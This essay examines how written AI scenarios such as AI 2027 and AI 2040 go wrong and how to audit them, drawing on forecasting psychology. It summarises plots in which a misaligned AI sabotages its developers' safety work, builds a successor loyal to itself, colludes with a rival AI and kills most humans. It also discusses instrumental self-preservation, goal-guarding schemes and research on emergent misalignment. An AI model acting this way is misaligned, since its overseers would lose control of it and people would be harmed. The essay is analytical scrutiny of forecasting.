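# Systematic Errors of Imagination in Written AI Scenarios, and How to Audit Them

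## What is a written AI scenario, and what counts as an error in one?

A written AI scenario describes how the development of advanced artificial intelligence could go, as a sequence of events, usually with dates. Forecasters and think tanks write scenarios because there is no past case to study, and because writing out the whole course of events makes them face questions that a general argument lets them skip. Military planners work through an invasion of Taiwan on paper for much the same reasons. The best-known AI scenario, AI 2027, has had millions of readers, including the US vice president, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

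Science fiction imagined AI futures before scenario writers did. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of the ways people think about the subject, explains why novels and films are poor guides. Novelists and filmmakers have to entertain, they tend to put AI into robot bodies because audiences can picture a robot, and hardly anyone holds them to account when the future turns out differently. Most scenario writers ask to be held to account, so it is fair to look for their errors. What counts as an error depends on what the writer was trying to do.

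### Four kinds of scenario

A narrative forecast is a single dated story offered as its writers' best guess about the future. One example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending; then they threw the draft away and began again, many times. The introduction to the web edition gives predictive accuracy as the goal, and they hoped that concrete predictions would let people work out years later who had been right. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that they also wrote it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but few had worked through what one would look like, and because a concrete story gives others something to disagree with.

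A scenario set presents planners with several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities. One example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In its "Plateau" branch, AI runs into a "data wall", American investment stalls, and by 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. Scenario sets are meant to help planners prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares this with defence planning, where people prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners choose contingencies that are plausible, would matter, and need preparation.

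In a tabletop exercise, or wargame, people play governments, companies or AIs, and an adjudicator (a person, a rulebook or an AI) decides what their moves achieve. Somebody then writes up the result. Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI futures, grew out of Avin's survey, which rated role-play among the most promising tools so long as the games are realistic and draw on data. A game brings together people with different knowledge who react to one another, which an author working alone can only imitate. The different kinds of scenario also inform one another; the AI 2027 team, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

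Finally, a prescriptive scenario describes what its writers think should happen. The same team published one in July 2026, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote AI 2027 and helped a little with its successor, gives one of Kokotajlo's reasons for releasing it. Kokotajlo wanted to set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a data-centre ban or a retraining scheme, voters can ask whether the politician has any picture of where things end up, and whether it is as good as this one.

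### The plots of AI 2027 and AI 2040

Both stories are about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In AI 2027, takeoff lasts about a year and is driven by a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, which produces better AI, which does the research faster. AI 2027 measures the loop with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 by September.

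AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its agents are unreliable in 2025 and take over more and more coding in 2026. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), which intensifies the race between the two countries. Agent-3, in March, is a superhuman coder. Agent-4, in September, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to train into it. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings, which depend on that vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which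 designs Agent-5 to serve it. Agent-5 is vastly superintelligent by mid-2028, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace against their owners' interests, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down, takes over most of its American rivals' computing power and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. An apparently loyal superintelligence follows in April 2028 and makes a deal with China's misaligned one, and humanity settles the solar system under a world government that the United States plainly controls.

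AI 2040: Plan A starts from nearly the same place. By the late 2020s the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030, and an American president proposes that China join a regime that neither side could gain by cheating. Both countries declare their chips and move them into data centres that the other side audits. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Training stops for a while, then resumes with all frontier research open to inspection. New data centres go where the rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, according to a passage quoted in the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause again, when AIs reach the level of top human experts. Those AIs do most of the work, so that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizen's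 dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Meanwhile billions of AIs work on how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once people are confident that they know how, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence comes soon after.

### Three failures of imagination

Overly human motives are goals or feelings that a writer gives to an AI because a person in its place would have them, without explaining how the system acquired them. Here is an invented example: "When the model learned that the lab meant to replace it, the insult stung. By June it had ruined the company out of spite." The writer doesn't explain what in the model's training would lead it to take offence. A human-like motive is an error only when that explanation is missing. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 with a chief executive who chafes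 at regulation, and admit that they risk anthropomorphising, but they do give an explanation, which readers can dispute. They derive Agent-4's drives from training that rewarded success at tasks and, outside a narrow range, could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. They also give individual copies no wish to survive, since shutdowns are routine in OpenBrain's research and a copy that resisted would get in the way.

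A scenario can show too little change in two ways. It can have one thing advance while the things it should affect stay as they are today: "By 2032 an AI could do any accountant's work for a dollar a day. The big accountancy firms hired their usual ten thousand graduates that autumn." It can also make progress itself slower than the evidence supports, for example by having machines in 2035 struggle with tasks that machines could already do when the scenario was written.

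Unconstrained magic is a capability that the plot uses with no mechanism, cost, time or limit stated. A scenario might read, "The superintelligence woke on Monday, and by Friday its robots ran every port on Earth. No army could respond, because it was smarter than all the generals." This passage explains the takeover by intelligence alone and leaves out the steel, shipping and electricity the robots would need. AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, gives a basis for its robot production estimate. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. AI 2027 concedes that this conversion is faster than any in history, and attributes the speed to superintelligences that instruct every worker and chase every supplier by phone. The estimate may be far too high, but a production engineer could say by how much. Nobody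 could do that for the port robots, because the passage doesn't say how they were built.

### Unlikely, simplified or late

Many things in a scenario look like these failures but aren't, most commonly an unlikely branch. Every detailed story contains improbable details, and good authors know which ones they are. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the AIs in AI 2027 a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%; the team included them because any other specific goals would have been unlikely too. Lifland also described a trap for writers who avoid improbable events. Suppose something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet over the five years that AI 2027 spans, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A story in which every month is likely can therefore be unlikely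 as a whole, because too little changes. In hindsight, Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few strange events.

A deliberate simplification is also acceptable if removing it wouldn't change the outcome. In AI 2040, the AIs begin their climb to superintelligence soon after the handover. Alexander writes that this is purely "for narrative flow" and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs asked for it. Moving the climb to 2100 wouldn't change the plan, so this simplification is acceptable. OpenBrain is also a simplification, standing in for whichever company leads, with its rivals three to nine months behind. If a second company level with OpenBrain would have changed the committee's vote, then the single leader is an assumption that needs defending.

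A wrong date is evidence of an error of imagination only when it misses for a reason, for instance because the writer assumed that some obstacle would stop progress and it did not. When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was its authors' modal year for superhuman AI, the single most likely one. Their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not, were later, as they explained in a note of November 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the scenario kept its date, partly because changing it "would be annoying", as Alexander put it in *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The authors also thought that the crucial stretch of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. If the same events happen in the same order in 2030, the date will have been wrong,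 but their account of how one event leads to another will have held up.

### Four grades of evidence

People who say that a scenario is wrong may have very different grounds for it. In descending order of strength:

1. The scenario contradicts itself.
2. It contradicts a known physical or economic limit.
3. Events contradicted it.
4. A critic finds it implausible.

Self-contradiction comes first because a critic can prove it from the text alone, and the author can respond only by fixing it. But strong evidence of an error doesn't make the error important. Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and describe a planned run of 10²⁸ as a thousand times more, when the ratio is 500. This is either a slip or generous rounding, and it doesn't affect the plot.

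Checking a scenario against physical or economic limits requires outside knowledge, but both sides can look it up. For 2026, *AI 2027* has AI drawing 33 gigawatts out of an American generating capacity of 1.34 terawatts, about 2.5%. A figure of two terawatts would have exceeded that capacity and been a clear error. Economic limits are less firm than physical ones. No country has converted car plants to robot plants as fast as *AI 2027* describes, but the lack of precedent doesn't make it impossible, so a critic has to show why nobody could do it.

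Comparing a scenario with events can reveal errors only after the fact, and only in claims that were presented as likely. One miss on a claim rated at 20% shows nothing, while a long run of misses on claims rated at 80% would be strong evidence of error. A set of alternative scenarios can fairly be faulted only if what happened lay outside all of them. In CFG's Plateau scenario, for example, AI progress stalls in 2026. That did not happen, but CFG offered Plateau as one of several contrasting futures, so the miss does not make CFG a bad forecaster.

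Implausibility is the weakest ground for calling something in a scenario an error, because it depends on the critic's expectations, which may themselves be wrong. Avin notes that the history of AI research shows how badly people predict which tasks will be easy for machines. Sarma and colleagues report that even experts with the same background, employer and evidence often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Such experts will find each other's scenarios implausible, and they cannot all be right.

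Such objections are worth keeping because they often point to an assumption the scenario depends on. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Washington would more likely seize the AI companies than regulate them, and cited Prohibition as proof that American politics can be that drastic. Kokotajlo's team could give an equally good account of why Washington would not, and neither side would have to concede. But the commenter also suspected that a deal with China and private ownership of the companies cannot coexist. If someone showed this, the objection would move from the bottom of the list to the top, because AI 2040 contains both.

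Events are much less useful for checking a prescriptive scenario. AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, Rodriguez and Cox report, so its main story is unlikely even by its own estimate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. In the scenario, America chooses well by assumption, while China and everyone else are supposed to behave as they really would. If no president ever proposes the deal, events will not show whether China would have accepted it or whether inspectors would have found the chips. The same is true of AI 2027's slowdown ending, which was judged less likely than the race and written partly to see what success would require.

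Critics can test a prescriptive scenario's conditional claims, such as whether the rest of the scenario would follow if the deal were made. Contradictions and broken limits count as heavily against these claims as they would against a forecast. AI 2040 does contain one claim that could be checked in 2030, that superintelligence would arrive that year without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. This claim can be scored only if the two governments ignore the plan.

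## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

Dates, names and figures make a scenario easier to check. They also make it seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s. The classic experiments predate today's AI scenarios, but in some of them professional forecasters made the same mistake.

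### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true. It can't be more probable than any of its parts, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People who judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Most people who read this thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

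In July 1982 they tried something similar on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters rated the narrower event more than three times as likely. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they rated at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a steep rise in oil prices.

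A fair objection to this experiment is that nobody in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so no individual forecaster broke the rule. The mention of Poland may have shown the second group a way relations could collapse, and they reasonably raised their estimates. In that case the first group made the mistake, by failing to think of Poland, and a scenario would have helped them. Tversky and Kahneman's guess about why the gap was smaller for the oil question fits this reading. They thought a big fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

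But reminders can't explain the errors people make with both options in front of them. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the error, so much of the effect came from the link between age and heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the two happening together. Scenarios contain many such links, so they may lead readers into the same error.

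Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The longer version rules out revenge, self-defence and every other motive, so it must be less probable. A writer who has an AI sabotage its makers out of resentment likewise rules out every other reason for sabotage, and may well convince more readers as a result. This could be one reason overly human motives so often go unchallenged.

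### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, had already proposed an explanation for part of this. People often judge how likely something is by running the situation forward in their heads and noticing how easily the outcome comes up. But they imagine some changes more readily than others, and tend to undo surprising events while leaving ordinary quantities, such as timing, unchanged. Students read about a Mr Jones, who is killed when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a crossing, and completed his family's thought, "If only...". When the story had Jones take an unusual route home, 33 students put him back on his normal one. When he was already on his normal route, only eight changed it. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier.

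A scenario seems good when it gets from the present to its ending without a step that surprises the reader. Kahneman and Tversky thought, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. If that's right, a story with thirty smooth steps will sound about as likely as a story with three. They also offered two hypotheses, noting that research was lacking. The first was that people who judge by scenarios will overrate dramatic turning points and underrate slow, incremental change. That would help explain scenarios with too little change, since much of what AI does to offices, schools and wages may arrive gradually, without an event that makes a good scene. The second was that people will favour an outcome with one good story behind it over an outcome that can happen in many different unlikely ways. This bias affects plans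 most, because each step in a plan looks sound, while the many ways it could fail each seem far-fetched. For example, it is easier to follow the chip deal in AI 2040 clause by clause than to imagine the many odd events that could wreck it.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Working through detailed scenarios can make every outcome seem more likely. Firms hire scenario consultants partly to cure overconfidence, on the theory that imagining more futures makes people less sure of their favourite. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent some twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, tested this theory by having experts work through a range of detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As the economist Bryan Caplan recounts on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about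 100% beforehand. Afterwards, the experts thought every outcome was more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. That expert would have had to cut the estimates by more than a third to get back to 100%.

Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays whole. The expert then imagines five separate ways it could break up and, judging each on its own, gives each about a 10% chance. The chance of a break-up is now 50%, but the chance that Canada stays whole is still 80%, because nobody asked the expert to imagine how that could happen. The total is 130%. This self-contradiction is the strongest grade of evidence, but it counts against the experts' numbers, not against any of the stories they imagined.

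Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in the scenario exercises, foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories, so their probabilities came closer to adding up to 100%. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte adds that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and that it grew as the stories became more detailed. When Tetlock's team pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

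The exercises may also have made the forecasts less accurate, but LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. However, the evidence covers only two topics, and if Canada had broken up in those years, the same inflated numbers would have looked accurate. According to LeCompte, scenario exercises can also help experts remember their old forecasts somewhat more accurately when the exercises deal with actual past conditions. When experts imagined alternative histories instead, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

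Scenario planners reply that they never asked anyone for probabilities. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes the planners' view that there are so many possible futures that one can only call them plausible or implausible. This answers the charge that they miscalculated probabilities, but their readers can still be misled, because they have to decide how much money and attention each future deserves just after reading several vivid stories.

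### Twelve steps

Suppose a scenario has twelve independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all twelve happen is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Even if each step has a 95% chance, which most people would treat as settled, the chance of all twelve is only 0.95¹², or about 54%.

Defenders of scenarios reply that the steps aren't independent, and they are often right. The 7% figure assumes independence. The correct method is to multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given all the steps before it. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other eleven has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 64% chance. If we know only that each of the twelve steps has an 80% chance taken alone, the chance of all twelve could be anything from zero to 80%.

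So the reply succeeds when a writer can say what links the steps. AI 2027 can do this for its technical steps. Having an AI in March that codes better than any human makes it more likely that an AI will do research better than any human by September, because the first helps to build the second. It is harder to do for the stolen weights, the leaked memo and the committee's vote, which depend on spies, a whistleblower and some frightened officials. Some steps may even make others less likely, as a front-page story about sabotage presumably does for a vote to keep using the AI responsible. Linked steps also fail together, so if the research feedback loop turns out to be weak, most of what AI 2027 describes after early 2027 fails too.

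The other reply is that only the gist of a story matters, and many stories share the same gist. If twenty mutually exclusive stories each have a 2% chance and all end in an AI takeover, together they give takeover at least a 40% chance. Tversky and Kahneman lend this some support, since they too warn that scenarios make people underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways. A reader who finds AI 2027's particular takeover far-fetched may be making that mistake.

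A critic might be wary of this argument until somebody has written out the other nineteen stories. The stories have to differ in more than minor details. If all twenty rely on one load-bearing assumption (an assumption whose removal changes the outcome), their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that assumption. For example, AI 2027's race ending could happen without biological weapons, but it requires a misaligned AI that people keep using. Somebody also has to count the stories that end differently, in which progress stalls, governments step in, or the AI turns out to be trustworthy. Otherwise the probabilities of all the endings may add up to more than 100%, as they did when Tetlock's experts judged Canada's possible futures.

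Critics can misuse multiplication too, because the number of steps in a story depends on how finely one divides it. If a critic splits a step with an 80% chance into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89%. Giving both 80% lowers the combined chance to 64%, though the critic has learned nothing new about the world. Enough splitting would make even events that happened, such as the Second World War, look impossible. Counting cases instead of assigning percentages is a partial remedy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and how many were both over 55 and had had one, errors fell from 65% to 25%, and to 11% among students who first estimated the number over 55. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 futures, ask in how many of them China steals the weights, and then ask in how many of those the memo leaks.

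### What stories need

Even a writer who gets the arithmetic right still has to produce a story, and stories have no room for probability distributions, as Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. The essay illustrates this with a few unreadable lines of science fiction, whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black discus with 45%. The author has to decide what the hero carries, even if the characters don't know. The AI Futures Project, which has drawn up its own list of the risks of writing scenarios, partly avoids this problem by putting its doubts in notes and writing two endings.

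Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people who have seen *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* treat the films as historical cases and ask whether AI will go the same way, even though they don't believe the films are prophecies. That question picks one very specific future out of an enormous number, and nearly all the evidence a person would need to believe in that future is needed just to single it out. The film provides no evidence for its future and none against it, so a scenario isn't wrong because it resembles a film.

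The journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts this last point in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) and calls it silly to dismiss AI risk as science fiction. But Lee objects that many predictions of doom are simplified in the ways that films are. Lee identifies four devices: the moment that changes everything, the one individual with unique powers, the machine with a human personality, and the genius whom nobody understands. Each can lead a writer into one of the three failures of imagination.

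Stories about machines with personalities lead writers to give AIs overly human motives. Audiences need a character they can follow, and HAL in *2001* is easier to follow than a file of numbers. Lee suspects that the same intuition lies behind predictions that billions of AIs will grow rich and powerful at our expense, because these predictions assume that AIs will have something like greed and ambition. Lee's evidence against this assumption is now out of date. In 2024 Lee could write that every powerful AI system that came to mind forgot its purposes at the end of a taxi ride or a conversation, but by late 2026 AI agents were working through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Still, an agent that pursues a long task need not be greedy, and a writer who makes it greedy has to explain how it became so.

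When a story gives one individual unique powers, its writer tends to change too little else. Spider-Man is the only person with his powers, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly predicted that the first superintelligent AI would become a "singleton", a single entity in control of the whole world. Lee asks what everybody else's AI is doing. Companies run many copies of a model for many customers, so the people whom a rogue AI attacks may have very capable AIs of their own. A story that gives the villain a superintelligence but leaves its victims with the previous year's technology has advanced only one side. The writer needs to justify that choice, for instance by having one company keep its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does.

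The sudden turning point leads to unconstrained magic because it lets a writer leave out the work behind a result. In *The Imitation Game*, a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing, Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to the machine and breaks the German codes within minutes. The real effort took months of refinement and thousands of people. Lee sees the same leap in Bostrom's account of an AI that redesigns itself into a superintelligence in as little as minutes or hours. Lee found that Meta was already using its Llama models in more than 30 ways to prepare the training data for Llama 3.1, yet the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736. One reader replied that self-improvement takes over only when AI removes the last human bottlenecks, so a gradual start doesn't rule out a sudden finish. That is reasonable, and it means a writer can describe specifically which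 bottlenecks remain and how the AI gets past them.

Writers can also avoid explaining how a plan works by making the superintelligence a misunderstood genius, too clever for people to follow. Lee answers that real geniuses can usually explain themselves, as Turing did to his superiors and to the hundreds of women who operated the machines. Perhaps a superintelligence could not. But even if the human characters can't understand the plan, the writer still has to tell the reader what the superintelligence used, how long it took and what it cost.

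## When are the AI's motives in a scenario too human?

Scenario writers usually decide what an AI does next by imagining themselves in its place. Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, explains why this goes wrong. People can predict each other this way because human brains share nearly the same design, but the method gives an answer just as quickly when the other mind is an AI. The writer concludes that an AI about to be switched off must be afraid, or that one whose work is credited to someone else must be bitter. But people feel fear and bitterness because those feelings helped their ancestors stay alive and keep their place in a group. An AI has no such ancestors, and any drives it has came from being trained to predict text and complete tasks well. The writer's guess therefore applies to the AI only if that training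 would have produced the same drive.

Yudkowsky's example is the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably found the woman attractive and painted as though any creature would, rather than reasoning that one with a separate evolutionary history would desire human women.

Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal wanted for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If that's right, a writer can't argue that an AI must want freedom, or must have outgrown cruelty, just because it is very intelligent. Some people reject the thesis because they think there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come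 to obey. But even if the thesis is right, it is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't establish how likely a sand-counter is when developers train a system on human writing and reward it for being useful, so it doesn't support any particular alien motive either.

### Feelings, instrumental goals and habits

Suppose a scenario contains the sentence "The AI would not let the lab delete it." A reader could explain this in at least three ways, and Yudkowsky's charge, as stated, applies to only one of them.

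The AI in a scenario might be afraid of dying. That is a human feeling, so the writer should explain to the reader how training produced it.

Or it might have work to finish. Bostrom argues in the same paper that some things are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. These are instrumental goals, which the AI wants for the sake of something else. An AI that counts sand and an AI that cures malaria would both get further with more computers, so the argument doesn't depend on greed. This answers Lee's objection to predictions that AIs will grow rich at our expense. But it only shows that resources would be useful to an AI. Whether a given AI goes after them depends on how far ahead it plans and what it risks by trying. The same reasoning can even count against self-preservation, as it does for the individual copies in AI 2027.

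Finally, the AI might be behaving as AIs behave in the books it learned from. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, from which the models learn to produce apologies, boasts, excuses and pleas for mercy. A scenario rarely has to settle whether a model feels anything when it produces a plea, because the plot depends on what the AI does.

The three explanations lead to different plots, so a writer can't know what happens next without choosing between them. If the lab promises that a successor will finish the work, an AI with an instrumental reason to survive should stop resisting, and a frightened one should not. An AI that is repeating a role might resist in a dramatic confrontation but accept deletion without comment when it comes as a line in a maintenance log.

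### How AI 2027 derives its AIs' goals

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the AI's "drives", a word they put in quotation marks, by its training. An agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to complete it, so training gives the model a tendency to seek a clear understanding. In the same way, training may give it a tendency to present its results in the best light.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the longer argument in five steps. Training on text teaches the model to play any role. Further training fixes one role, roughly that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts that role, since a convincing lie can earn a reward. The model may keep the word "honest" but loosen its meaning. It may also gather information or flatter people because this helps with its tasks. After enough repetition,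 it may do so even when it doesn't help, since working out the reason each time wastes computation. Eventually the goals largely stop changing. Later, when huge numbers of copies are doing AI research on their own, they may scheme to keep the goals they have.

Kokotajlo supports the third step with a small experiment. Researchers trained a neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. It had learned a proxy, a goal that coincided with success in training but wasn't the intended one. Kokotajlo speculates that an AI trained on thousands of computer games might similarly come to want any visible score to rise, so that a counter added to its office chat program would distract it from its work. A scenario writer would be unlikely to think of that motive by imagining themselves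 in the AI's place.

Three members of the team then estimated how likely each of six sources was to feature prominently in the goals of an AI like Agent-3. More than one source can feature prominently, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of the AI's goals | Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
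| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or scoring well on the training metric | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, and instrumental goals wanted for their own sake | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as roles learned from fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The AI 2027 team offers the supplement on the scenario's website as justification for assuming that superhuman AIs won't have the goals their developers intended. The estimates support a weaker claim, that the goals will probably differ from the intended ones in some respect. They give much less support to any particular set of goals, and the three authors disagree by as much as 45 percentage points on a single row. All three also gave at least an 80% chance to what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. He compares this to a company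 that maximises profit until a disaster strikes outside its own door. In the story, Agent-4 pursues its goals more consistently than that.

The supplement also relies heavily on comparisons with people. One is a young engineer who thinks the American military is unethical, takes a well-paid job with a defence contractor, and comes to think better of the military. The comparison is about what incentives do to anything that learns from them. Kokotajlo isn't asking how the AI would feel about the job, so this isn't the mistake that Yudkowsky described. There is a mechanism for the AI too: a model that stops to check whether its work benefits humanity completes fewer tasks, so training favours models that believe it does. But Kokotajlo also uses people as evidence against one of the six sources. Most people aren't obsessed with their own reward signals, with drug addicts as the nearest exception,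 and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to doubt that AIs will be.

### Krier's objection and the authors' reply

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In a list of nine complaints about AI 2040, Krier calls its picture of AI the "Sand God" view. On this view, AIs have drives, are inherently misaligned, and will inevitably take over because power is useful for any goal. Krier says the dispute is over whether AI's capability has to arrive as "a unitary entity with drives of its own", not over how capable AI will become. Krier prefers the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded job.

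The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* by asking how else anyone is supposed to talk about AI behaviour. The team wrote that engineers at the leading companies speak of their models' motivations every day because it is "useful and predictive to take the intentional stance". Taking the intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, you can predict many of a chess program's moves by saying that it wants to protect its queen, without supposing that it has any feelings about the queen. The team added that their scenario has many AIs with many different goals, and that they don't predict a single AI with a single set of values.

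The first half of the reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban words like "motive" altogether. It can't show that a scenario has chosen the right motives, because a wrong motive also yields predictions, which will be wrong. The second half is fair to AI 2040, which has billions of AIs, but it fits AI 2027 less well. The race ending of AI 2027 depends on the copies of Agent-4 working toward the same goals and building a successor that serves them. If the copies had wanted different things, some of them might have exposed the others. Krier gives reasons to doubt that the copies would be this united but doesn't show that they wouldn't be, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

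The team did make one concession when they referred Krier to the goals supplement for their reasoning. They said they believe it "has been mostly obsoleted by now", but didn't say what had replaced it. The supplement gives Agent-4 a reason to turn on its makers other than that robots in films do, so readers of AI 2027 now have an explanation of its motives that the team no longer fully endorses.

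### Motives can also be too alien

A writer who heeds Yudkowsky's warning may overcorrect and produce an AI with nothing human about it, such as one that speaks English but cares only about counting grains of sand. This was easier to defend in 2008, when nobody knew how advanced AI would be built. Today's systems begin by learning to imitate people, so a writer whose AI shows no trace of that in its behaviour also needs to explain why.

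Under "something else", Kokotajlo's supplement includes the possibility that AIs pick up goals from writing about AI. The evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents claiming that AIs tend to cheat for reward, and the models then cheated more. If models partly play the role of "an AI" as their training data describes it, future systems could get their goals from science fiction. A scenario's AI might then resemble HAL because it was trained on stories about HAL, so the resemblance alone wouldn't be a good reason to dismiss the scenario. Kokotajlo adds that this holds only if later training on tasks doesn't remove the effect, and whether it does is an open question.

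Two other papers from 2025 support the same conclusion. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said AIs should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would give someone insecure code without warning them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers at OpenAI, traces much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity they named a "toxic persona". The pattern was also strong when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

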